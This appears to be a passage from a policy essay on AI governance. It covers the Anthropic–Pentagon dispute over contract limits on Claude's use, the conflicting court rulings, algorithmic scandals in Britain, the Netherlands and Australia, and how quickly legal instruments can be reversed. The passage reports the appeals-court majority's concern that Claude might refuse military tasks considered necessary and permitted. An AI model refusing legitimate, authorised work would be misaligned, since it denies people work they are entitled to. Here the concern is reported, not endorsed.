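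Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. In early March the Pentagon issued formal designations under two statutes. Anthropic challenged them on 9 March in courts in San Francisco and Washington.

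The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their officials should decide which lawful things the military does, and that a supplier that objects to some uses might fail the armed forces during an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. Michael has since told CNBC, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that the Pentagon's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, who can't rely on a model that its maker won't let them use for weapons.

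Anthropic replies that Claude is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. It says it never objected to particular military operations, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In its view, the government was free to stop buying Claude but not to punish the company for its opinions.

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The statute concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would. The government had by then dropped its claim that the company had a back door into Claude. Michael's memo justifying the designation had listed Anthropic's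 "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin added that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

In the Washington case, by contrast, the appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

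ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, in the majority's view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and permitted. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions does not count as a supply chain risk under the law.

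The two statutes only partly explain why the courts disagreed. Lin had accepted the claim of retaliation, but the Washington majority rejected it, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. The ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and Lin's decision against the wider ban still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports its argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad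 importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

In autumn 2025, before the press covered the dispute, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove the limits in its contract. A contract term lasts only as long as both sides accept it, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. Publicity seems to have affected how severely Anthropic was punished more than whether the limits survived. It also brought the company allies, including former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google who filed a brief in its support.

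The dispute also raises the question of who should set such limits. Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding how the armed forces operate, which resembles the argument that citizens should decide how much authority to give machines. Someone could support both of Anthropic's limits and still prefer that Congress impose them. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The third would limit delegation directly, but its effect depends on how the company and the Pentagon define "high-stakes", and a later contract could leave it out.

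### When attention ended the system itself

Public opinion can also turn against the software. When the British government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise the grades teachers had proposed. On 13 August students learned that the algorithm had lowered almost 40% of their A-level grades. Many lost university places, and students protested in the streets. Four days later the government reverted to the teachers' grades wherever these were higher. The head of the regulator resigned the following week, and the prime minister removed the top civil servant at the education department.

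In the Netherlands, a scandal over childcare benefits took years to become politically visible. From the mid-2000s the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, and often made them repay everything they had received because of a minor error. It also used a risk-scoring model that took nationality into account. The country's highest administrative court upheld the full-repayment rule until October 2019. By then journalists and two persistent members of parliament had made the parents' cases widely known. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry described an "unprecedented injustice", and in January 2021 the whole government resigned.

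The parents were entitled to at least €30,000 each, and the government later created a public register of the algorithms it uses. But the prime minister's party came first again in the election that March, and he stayed in office. The case also weakens the argument for courts, since judges had helped keep the rule in place until the affair became public.

Australia's Robodebt scheme had already ended when the Labor Party, then in opposition, promised to hold a royal commission into it, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry. Labor won the 2022 election, and in July 2023 the commission made 57 recommendations and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". A separate investigation found that twelve current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. The change of government helped, because the new ministers had little reason to protect a scheme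 their opponents had created.

All three scandals had victims with a clear grievance and officials whom people could blame. British students also all received their results on the same morning, so they could compare them immediately. The governments removed or repaired particular systems, but none responded with a general limit on how far an agency may cut its staff.

The benefits agency is unlikely to have a results day of its own, but it could create something similar by publishing an independent audit on a fixed date each year. If the audit found 14,000 wrong decisions, reporters would have a figure to ask about. Managers would probably resist publication for the same reason.

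### How long each kind of measure lasts

The time it takes to undo a measure depends on its legal form. The table gives typical cases, and the details vary by country.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | How fast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | A higher court, the same court in a later case, or often the legislature | Months to decades | *Roe v. Wade* stood for 49 years |
| Rule based on a statute | The agency after public comment, or the legislature | Often more than a year | The duty to explain credit refusals outlasted guidance withdrawn in 2025 |
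| Guidance | The head of the agency | As little as a day | The EEOC removed its documents on hiring software a week after the change of government |
| Contract term | The parties, or a buyer that ends the contract | Days to years | The Pentagon asked for an end to Anthropic's limits within months of signing an agreement |
| Technical standard | The body that wrote it; a government can also stop relying on it | Usually years | The White House called for changes to NIST's AI framework in July 2025 |

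These speeds have exceptions. The US Congress can cancel a recently issued rule with simple majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. A standard written by a government agency, such as NIST's framework, is more exposed to a change of government than one from an international committee. Legislators can also postpone a statute before it takes effect, as they did in Colorado and with the EU's duties for high-risk systems.

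Instruments that take longer to undo usually take longer to create, too. An advocate who wants the benefits agency to keep 60 trained caseworkers might get a contract term this year but a statute only in five years, when the agency may have just 20 left. It makes sense to seek the contract term first and campaign for the statute in the meantime. The inventories of federal AI systems followed this path, from a presidential order to an act of Congress.

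A measure can also remain in law after officials stop enforcing it, as the EEOC did with disparate impact. The applicants suing Workday now have to pay for their own lawyers and statistical analysis.
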